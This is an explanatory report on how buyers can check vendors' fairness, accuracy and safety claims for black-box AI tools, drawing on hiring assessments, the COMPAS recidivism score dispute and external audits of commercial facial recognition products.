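# Can enterprises verify the fairness and safety claims of black-box AI vendors?

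## What a vendor claims and what a buyer can see

Companies, hospitals and public agencies buy AI tools to make or inform decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whose face matches a photograph, or which patient may be falling ill. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the tool, and the buyer, which laws often call the deployer, is the organisation that buys or licenses it and uses it on people. Vendors commonly treat how their tools work as proprietary, so a buyer who wants to know whether a tool is fair, accurate or safe has to start with what the vendor says. Auditing is the main way to learn more. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it as the systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria fixed beforehand, and list checking developers' claims as one of its main uses.

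Aon, a consulting firm, sells hiring tests to employers and says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. It has marketed the tests as "bias-free" and "fair", with "no adverse impact". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, quotes these claims in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. It alleges that they are deceptive and that the tests disadvantage applicants on the basis of race and disability. The allegations are unproven, and the ACLU was representing a client with discrimination charges pending against Aon. But the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) also cites Aon's own study of gridChallenge, a cognitive test in the form of a game, in which non-white test-takers scored lower on average than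 white ones, with the widest gap for Black test-takers. The study does not settle whether "no adverse impact" is false, because the effect of a score gap on hiring depends on the pass mark.

An employer buying a black-box hiring tool has a brochure, perhaps an auditor's report, and the tool's scores for its own applicants. It cannot tell from these whether the auditor examined the version now on sale or tested it on people like those applicants. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that buyers also struggle to compare vendors on fairness, because all of them make strong claims about "unbiased models".

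### Four kinds of claim

"Bias-free" is too vague to check as it stands, and vendors usually combine it with other claims that need different kinds of proof. The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a San Jose company whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems, includes all the main types of claim. According to the FTC, IntelliVision claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces, that the software had zero gender or racial bias, that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, and that a photo or video could not fool it. The company settled, so these too are allegations.

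When a vendor says it trained its system on millions of faces, it is making a claim about its procedure. Only records (the training data, the code and the engineers' logs) can confirm that claim. Biometric Update reported in *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* that the company had actually used images of about 100,000 people. Nobody could have discovered that number by testing the finished product on faces. Even a vendor that follows its stated procedure exactly can produce a bad tool.

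A vendor that says its tool has "zero bias" is claiming that it meets a numerical fairness standard, but without giving a number. Testing the claim requires choosing a measure (such as pass rates or false match rates), the groups to compare, and the largest acceptable gap between them. The evidence is then a table of results by group, with the number of people each rate is based on and a description of the people tested.

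A claim of high accuracy means that the tool predicts or recognises what the vendor says it does. To test a face-matching tool, a tester needs photographs of people whose identity is already known. Hiring tools are harder to test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US agencies accept three kinds of evidence under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which they adopted in 1978 (EEOC, 2024). A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with job performance, a content study shows that the test samples the work itself, and a construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. Correlating scores with performance is difficult because an employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how those the tool rejected would have performed. A result from one workforce may also not hold in another, which is the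 reason for local validation, or testing a tool on the buyer's own population and use before relying on it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2020 review by Raghavan and colleagues that found substantial variation in how 18 vendors of hiring assessments validated their tests.

The promise that a photo cannot fool the software is a claim about safety in use. The evidence for it comes from people who try to make the tool fail in conditions like the buyer's, and from a log of failures after launch. No number of passed tests can prove "cannot". If 300 attempts all fail to fool a system, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper bound after no successful attacks in *n* trials is roughly 3/*n*). A buyer can check the claim if the vendor instead states a rate and the kinds of attack it tried.

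In the United States, the FTC (2024) told companies that sell biometric tools, in its guidance, that they need proof of a "bias-free" claim when they make it, and that testing afterwards is not enough. Bloomberg Government reported in *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) that the proposed order against IntelliVision barred claims about lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". A buyer can therefore reasonably ask for the test that the vendor had on file when it made the claim.

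### Access and types of audit

The claims a tester can confirm depend on the tester's access. With black-box access, a tester can submit inputs and see outputs, but can't see the code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). With white-box access, a tester can inspect the code, weights or internal workings. A reviewer with neither may still receive documents and data, such as design papers, validation studies or records of past scores. The reviewer can use these to answer questions that querying the model would not, provided the documents are complete and describe the product on sale.

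Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability to submit queries of the auditor's own choosing. A buyer that only receives scores has less access than that and cannot submit one résumé twice with only the name changed. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, ran this test on eight public AI platforms, using three fictitious résumés, each under 18 names that signalled different races and genders. Because only the name changes, a consistent difference in scores must come from the name. Such tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit, which is sometimes too little.

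Audits also differ in the tester's relation to the vendor. In an internal audit, the vendor's own staff test the tool. In an adversarial audit, outsiders test it without the vendor's permission or help, and choose their own questions and data. A cooperative audit falls between the two, since the vendor agrees to outside testing and gives the auditors privileged access on negotiated terms. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, introduced the term and describes an audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play games. pymetrics said that it tested every model for adverse impact before release. The auditors confirmed this claim about procedure by reading the source code, but they did not investigate whether performance in the games predicts performance in the job.

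Researchers define "external" auditors differently. Cen and Alur use the term for auditors whom the audited company hires, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company does not hire. Wilson and colleagues use "external" for experts with no tie to the company and no privileged access. A buyer who reads "externally audited" in a brochure should ask the vendor which meaning it intends.

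### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Most numerical fairness claims about hiring tools rest on one calculation from US regulation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule produces substantially different results for a protected group. A vendor that excludes race and sex from a model's inputs can partly answer a charge of disparate treatment, but the exclusion does not rule out disparate impact, because a postal code or university name can act as a proxy for race.

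Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes, here 50% for men and 35% for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is below that threshold, and the tool would have had to pass 40 women to reach it.

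The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines describes the threshold as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", meant to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies. It gives examples of the rule failing in both directions. An employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but the numbers are too small to conclude anything. If a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualified 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide, the selection rates would be 90% and 96%, and the ratio would be 0.94, well above the threshold. The agencies would still treat the ban as having an adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

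A buyer needs the counts as well as the ratio, because the ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If a tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as 50 of 100 men against 35 of 100 women would appear by chance about 3% of the time, on a standard test of two proportions. With 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is still 0.70, but a gap that large would appear by chance about a third of the time.

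Even a solid ratio below 0.8 does not establish unlawful discrimination. Under the Guidelines an employer may defend a test that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job. (The Guidelines' own future is uncertain, since the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called them an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.)

A ratio above 0.8 can also mislead, depending on how applicants are grouped. The EEOC compares men with women and racial groups with one another, but does not require employers to compare, say, Black women with white women. Suppose four groups have equal numbers of applicants, and a tool passes 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men. Men and women then pass at the same rate, as do Black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1.0, but comparing the four groups separately gives a ratio of 0.67.

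The vendor's figure also covers only one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* separates a tool's behaviour from the outcomes of the hiring process around it, and the two can diverge within a few stages. If the same group has an impact ratio of 0.9 at each of three successive stages, its overall ratio is 0.73.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the tool works. A coin toss would pass men and women at about the same rate but predict nothing about them. The Guidelines require evidence of validity only where there is adverse impact, so a vendor whose ratio shows none may never have had a legal reason to show that its test measures anything.

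Webster found that several AI models that looked relatively unbiased were close to a coin toss in practice, because they could not tell experience relevant to a job from irrelevant experience. Webster tested free chatbots from 2025, not vendors' hiring products, so the finding shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is among tools on sale. Webster also cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that predict personality from documents such as résumés. Their output changed with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format. When scores change for reasons like that, a gap between groups, or the lack of one, is hard to interpret.

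### Who controls the audit

Webster summarises a study by Kassir and colleagues that reports good figures for one hiring platform, covering about 400,000 candidates and 60 models built for 26 employers. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black against white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic against white and 0.98 for women against men. The researchers have ties to the platform. That is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but a buyer cannot repeat the calculation, so its confidence has to depend partly on how free the researchers were to reach and publish a worse result.

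Auditor independence is that freedom, and it comes down to five practical questions.

- Who selects the auditor? A vendor that can shop among auditors can avoid the strict ones, and the auditors know it.
- Who pays? An auditor who lives on vendors' fees has a reason to please them. Brookings recommends payment before the auditor delivers the results, and no other financial relationship between the two.
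- Who sets the scope? An auditor may examine one model or a random sample of many, and may or may not ask whether the tool predicts anything. A narrow brief can produce an honest report that leaves out the claim the buyer cares about.
- Who grants access? If the vendor picks the data and code to hand over, the auditor has to find some way to check that they match the product in use. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith.
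- Who may publish? Where the vendor can suppress a bad report, the reports that buyers get to read are disproportionately the good ones.

An auditor can be independent of the vendor in some of these respects and not in others. Adversarial auditors appoint themselves, find their own funding, set their own scope and publish what they like, but they have only the access they can get from outside. A cooperative auditor may read the source code, on terms the vendor has agreed to beforehand.

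## The COMPAS recidivism score and the dispute over its fairness

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment that American courts, jails and probation departments use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its vendor is Northpointe, now called equivant. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, carried out an adversarial audit of the tool by comparing the scores of thousands of Florida defendants with their later arrests. It concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair, and both sides' figures were sound.

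### What the vendor discloses

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, which are filled in from interviews with defendants and from their criminal records. The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The general and violent recidivism scores use only some of the items. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), most of the 137 are "needs factors" that are not used in the risk prediction.

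COMPAS converts a raw score into a rank within a reference population, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70% risk, as Severson (2026) explains in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. A buyer therefore has to know which population the vendor used. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a Wisconsin Department of Corrections staff memo, dealt with setting the scale for Wisconsin after the department had used COMPAS statewide for more than four years.

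Severson says hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, the sheriff's office uses it to score people entering the jail, mainly to help decide whether to release them before trial. All 57 probation departments in New York State outside New York City used it at the time of the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*.

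Northpointe has published which variables enter each risk scale but keeps the weights secret. Two of its representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, wrote in 2020 that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this claim in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and object that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. If Jackson and Mendoza are right, agencies knew more about COMPAS than buyers of a typical black-box tool know about theirs, but defendants and outside researchers still could not recompute a score.

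### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is a large user of COMPAS in a state with strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how ProPublica's reporters requested scores from the sheriff's office and received them for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who had a pretrial assessment, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the records to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches. The reporters checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75%.

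Northpointe's practitioner guide describes the recidivism score as a prediction of a new offence within two years, so ProPublica counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. According to the guide, supervising agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones, so ProPublica counted defendants with either a medium or a high score as flagged. After ProPublica dropped people whose follow-up was too short, 7,214 defendants remained, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

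| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had flagged. For Black defendants it was 45% (805 of 1,795), nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated low, was higher for white defendants. COMPAS therefore tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants who were not rearrested and understate the risk of white defendants who were. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, rather than both medium and high scores,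 the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after the model accounted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. This claim about what drives the score later proved much weaker than the results in the table.

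### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe instead calculated the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people flagged by the tool who reoffended. The PPV was similar for the two groups, a property that statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts show the same pattern, with a PPV of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), also rejected ProPublica's conclusion. They tested calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and found that COMPAS met this standard.

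Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) checked both sides' claims against the Broward data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones. Its error rates also differed by race across the whole range of cut-offs.

The two sides had answered different questions. A judge looking at a score of 8 wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, and whether that rate differs by race. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway.

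COMPAS did less well by Northpointe's preferred standard when men and women were compared. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with a high score. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. A buyer that chooses the wrong version of a tool can therefore get less fair results than the vendor's own evidence suggests.

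### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. The argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the false negative rate, and FPR is the false positive rate.

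Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so the tool flags 350 of the 500 people who reoffend. Those 350 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, an FPR of about 0.47. The second group has a base rate of 0.4, so the tool flags 280 of the 400 people who reoffend and about 187 of the 600 who do not, an FPR of about 0.31. People who do not reoffend are therefore much more likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

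Equalising the false positive rates would break predictive parity. With a false positive rate of 0.31 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups, a flagged defendant would have a 69% risk of reoffending in the group with the higher base rate and a 60% risk in the other. A judge would then have reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was bound to appear, but the identity does not determine its size. COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. If it had missed 28% of both groups and kept its PPV of 59% for white defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%. A vendor that cites the mathematics to explain why a gap exists still has to account for its size.

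Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- A score should mean the same risk in each group.
- People who reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
- People who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in each group.

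A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so a county that replaced COMPAS with judges' own risk estimates would face the same conflict.

A buyer still has to choose a measure, and the sensible choice depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty. Among non-reoffenders, the average penalty then differs between two groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and an extra penalty of 12 months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white non-reoffenders. If a flag brought help instead, such as a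 place in a treatment programme, the people wrongly rated low-risk would lose out.

The four-fifths rule for hiring uses another measure, which compares selection rates between groups. COMPAS rated 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants low risk. A hiring tool with the same figures would fail the rule, but Chouldechova sets this comparison aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. So a buyer can't check a claim that a tool is "fair" until the vendor names the measure, the groups, the cut-off and the outcome.

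ProPublica counted arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two groups have the same true rate of violence, 3%, but police watch one of them more closely. People in that group who will never be violent pick up more of the risk factors that a tool counts. As a result, the tool is right about more than 50% of the people it flags in the less-policed group but only 11% in the more-policed group. The problem applies to both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because neither Northpointe's measure nor ProPublica's can detect bias already in the arrest records.

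### Mistakes in the audit

ProPublica published its data and code, and other researchers found errors in both its sample and its statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by assessment date and found a mistake in the two-year samples. ProPublica had correctly removed people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two years, but it had kept rearrested people who were assessed just as recently. The samples therefore contained too many reoffenders.

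This mistake inflates the base rates and the PPVs, including the 63% and 59% that support Northpointe's case. It has little effect on the false positive rate, which ProPublica calculated only among people who were not rearrested, or on the false negative rate, which it calculated only among those who were. The error therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than it affects the figures that support Northpointe.

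Northpointe's practitioner's guide prints a regression formula in which the violent recidivism score falls in a straight line with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested this without access to the software. They reasoned that the lowest possible raw score at any age should belong to someone with no criminal history and a first arrest at that age. If the formula were right, these lowest scores would lie along a straight line, but they lay along a bent one. For the general score, each extra year of age lowered the minimum by about 0.056 points up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

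ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands, which cannot capture a curve like that. Race is correlated with age in the Broward data, so in a model that handles age badly, an effect of age may appear to be an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect, adding race to a linear model barely helped to predict the rest of the score, reducing the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, though they could not confirm this because they lacked the answers to many of the questionnaire's items.

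Rudin and colleagues' result undermines the claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, all else equal. It does not affect the error rates, which come from counts and require no assumption about the formula. But they also found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence that a vendor has built race into a tool.

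Northpointe responded that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" of the score and was not a technical document. A buyer who relied on the printed formula would still have misunderstood how the product treated age. Rudin and colleagues could find the discrepancy only because the scores were public.

Comparing scores with outcomes across thousands of people shows how often a tool errs on average, but checking one person's score requires the formula and that person's inputs. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether someone had mistyped his record, the software had miscalculated, or the formula really produced that score.

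### How well COMPAS predicts

The dispute over race drew attention away from accuracy, where the evidence is less favorable to Northpointe. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. ProPublica used a closely related statistic and got 0.64 for the three risk labels and 0.66 for the ten-point score, with almost no difference between Black and white defendants. Northpointe's own study reported an AUC of 0.68. That is below the 0.70 the company had cited as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy, although the New York study found 0.71 for people on probation there.

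Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College asked whether COMPAS predicted recidivism better than untrained people. Criminal Legal News reports that volunteers who read seven details about each Broward defendant were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. According to Route Fifty's *Study* (2018), a predictor that used only two variables also did as well as the software. Equivant objected that the researchers wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had no independent sample to validate their results. The objection about inputs does not affect the accuracy comparison, because Dressel and Farid compared predictions with outcomes.

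The finding about volunteers was surprising. The psychologist John Monahan told Scientific American that six decades of studies had favoured statistical prediction over unguided human judgement. The finding about simple models has firmer support. Rudin and colleagues cite work on several data sets in which short, readable rules predicted reoffending as accurately as complex machine learning. One example predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A buyer can test a rule like this on its own records before it pays for a secret formula, and ask the vendor to show that the formula is more accurate.

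### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged the secrecy of COMPAS. Prosecutors had charged him in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that he pleaded no contest to stealing a car and guilty to fleeing an officer. The presentence report given to the judge included a COMPAS assessment. Loomis argued that relying on it violated his right to due process because Northpointe treated the score's workings as a trade secret.

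The state's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the court noted that Northpointe's 2015 guide explained which factors the scores drew on, mostly criminal history, and held that Loomis could verify his own answers and his public record. The paper objects that checking the inputs does not show whether the software combines them in a sound way. The dispute over age lends some support to that objection, because a later edition of the same guide contained the formula that Northpointe went on to call informal.

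The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to determine how severe a sentence should be, and they must explain that it is only one of several factors. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning about its limitations, including that the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors behind the score. The law scholar Brandon Garrett, quoted by Rudin and colleagues, found it ironic that the court trusted judges to discount the score where appropriate, since a judge understands how the software arrived at it no better than the defence does.

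The case also involved a use the vendor had not designed the tool for. The *Loomis* opinion describes COMPAS as a tool to help a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Evidence that it works for those purposes would not show that courts should use it in sentencing.

### A new validation in 2026

COMPAS is still in use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its re-entry report for fiscal 2025 that it uses COMPAS from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending and to guide supervision and enrolment in programmes. Independent tests remain uncommon. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, published a decade after ProPublica's audit, still used the Broward data, one of the few public datasets with both individual scores and outcomes.

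The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. Jackson and Mendoza of Northpointe validated the tool there in 2020. For a newer study, a draft dated January 2026, the jail turned to Severson, an outside researcher, who compared the assignments with misconduct records for 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024. The study measured violations of jail rules, so its results don't show whether COMPAS predicts reoffending after release.

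Severson found an AUC of 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance, though sorting people into only three levels probably understates how well the underlying score ranks them. Infractions occurred in 27% of maximum-security bookings and 10% of minimum-security ones, but people in maximum security also stayed almost three times as long on average, which gave them more time to break a rule. Over equal periods, the infraction rate was only 17% higher in maximum security than in minimum, and barely higher in medium than in minimum. The tool does carry some information, since the odds of at least one infraction were still 2.35 times as high in maximum as in minimum security after Severson adjusted for length of stay.

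Severson ran this test without the weights, which are still proprietary. The test needed only the security levels, the dates of each stay and the record of infractions, all of which the jail already had. The study broke down its results by age and sex but not by race, so it does not show whether either Northpointe's or ProPublica's measure of fairness would hold in that jail.

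## Facial recognition tested from outside

ProPublica needed two years of arrest records to judge whether COMPAS had been right about a defendant. Face software is easier to check because a tester can show it a photograph of someone whose sex or identity is already known. Several vendors also sell it as an online service open to any software developer, so outsiders can get black-box access by opening an account. Starting in 2017, researchers used this access to run adversarial audits of several vendors at once and published the vendors' names.

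### Gender Shades

The first of these audits tested a feature that labels a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began by examining two existing sets of test photographs and found that 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A product could therefore mislabel most dark-skinned women and still score well on either set.

The researchers built their own set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, which governments post online under permissive licences. The members came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. Darker-skinned women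 made up 21% of the set.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. No vendor's documentation gave accuracy figures for this feature on an existing test set, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

| Share of faces labelled with the wrong sex, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
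|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A vendor that published only its overall accuracy could have advertised 88% to 94%, but darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The test set included about 270 of these women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them has a margin of error of roughly five points, far too small to explain the gap between groups. Random guessing would produce a 50% error rate, and Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a US House committee that errors reached 47% for some women with the darkest skin types.

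The African portraits tended to be less sharp than the European ones, which might have produced the gap by itself. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the result does not show that skin colour caused it. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the vendors' training data. They could not check this because the vendors did not disclose that data.

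### How the named vendors responded

The researchers sent their paper to the three vendors in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits and added two vendors, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

All three original vendors had released new versions, IBM within 66 days of receiving the paper and the others after about six months. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates for any group.

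| Gap in percentage points | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Its 2018 results resembled those of the named vendors a year earlier, as one would expect if public naming had prompted those vendors to act. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how Amazon or Kairos would have scored in 2017. The speed of the named vendors' improvements shows that they could have made them sooner. Their overall accuracy also rose, so improving results for one group did not worsen them for everyone else.

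The vendors may have tuned their products to this particular test, since Buolamwini and Gebru had published enough detail for a company to rebuild the set of portraits. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran a check with different photographs, of 80 celebrities, which they reported in *Saving Face* (2020). On labelling sex, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which had been publicly audited by then, and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not.

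The improvement carried over to new faces but not to other tasks. When the same products estimated age, with a margin of eight years allowed, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and the products again performed worst on darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11 points, so the public audits of sex labelling had brought Microsoft and Amazon no visible advantage on age. The sample of eighty celebrities is small, but Raji and colleagues cautiously suggest that vendors fix only what an audit publicly measures. A buyer who hears that a vendor "addressed" a critical audit should ask which feature the vendor fixed.

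Naming the companies in the audits may have had wider effects, though these are harder to trace to the audits. In June 2020, after protests across the United States over racism and policing, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners and legislators had cited the audits, but the protests were the immediate trigger.

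### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed Raji and Buolamwini's results for its Rekognition product as soon as they appeared, in January 2019. Matt Wood, a manager at the company's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, responded in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objection was that labelling someone's sex and matching someone's identity are separate features, with different technology and training data, so errors in the first don't show how well the second works. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same complaint about the press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019).

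Wood also objected to how the researchers had run the test. Rekognition gives each result a confidence score, and Amazon told police to rely only on matches scoring at least 99%. The researchers had not said what threshold they used, and they had tested a version that Amazon replaced in November 2018. (If that update narrowed the gap, publicity from the audit cannot have been the whole cause, because the audit was published later.) Amazon had itself tested 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. When it searched for parliamentarians' faces among a million other images at the 99% threshold, it found no false matches.

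In her reply, reported in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini argued that every system that analyses faces needs to be checked for bias, that customers may go on using old versions, and that a system can be wrong even when it reports high confidence. She also said that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test images for anyone to judge the result. A group of 26 researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, backed her in a letter. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they added that ethnic categories are a poor substitute for skin type, because a test set of lighter-skinned Black faces could hide the problem that the audit had found.

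Amazon was partly right on the first point. An error rate of 31% in labelling sex doesn't mean that 31% of identity matches are wrong, or even that there are more wrong matches for the same people, but it is a reason to test identity matching too. Amazon reported zero false matches, which any system can achieve if the threshold is high enough. The post did not say how many true matches the system missed at that setting, so the figure is hard to interpret.

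Amazon's assurance about the 99% confidence threshold did not match how one customer used Rekognition. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

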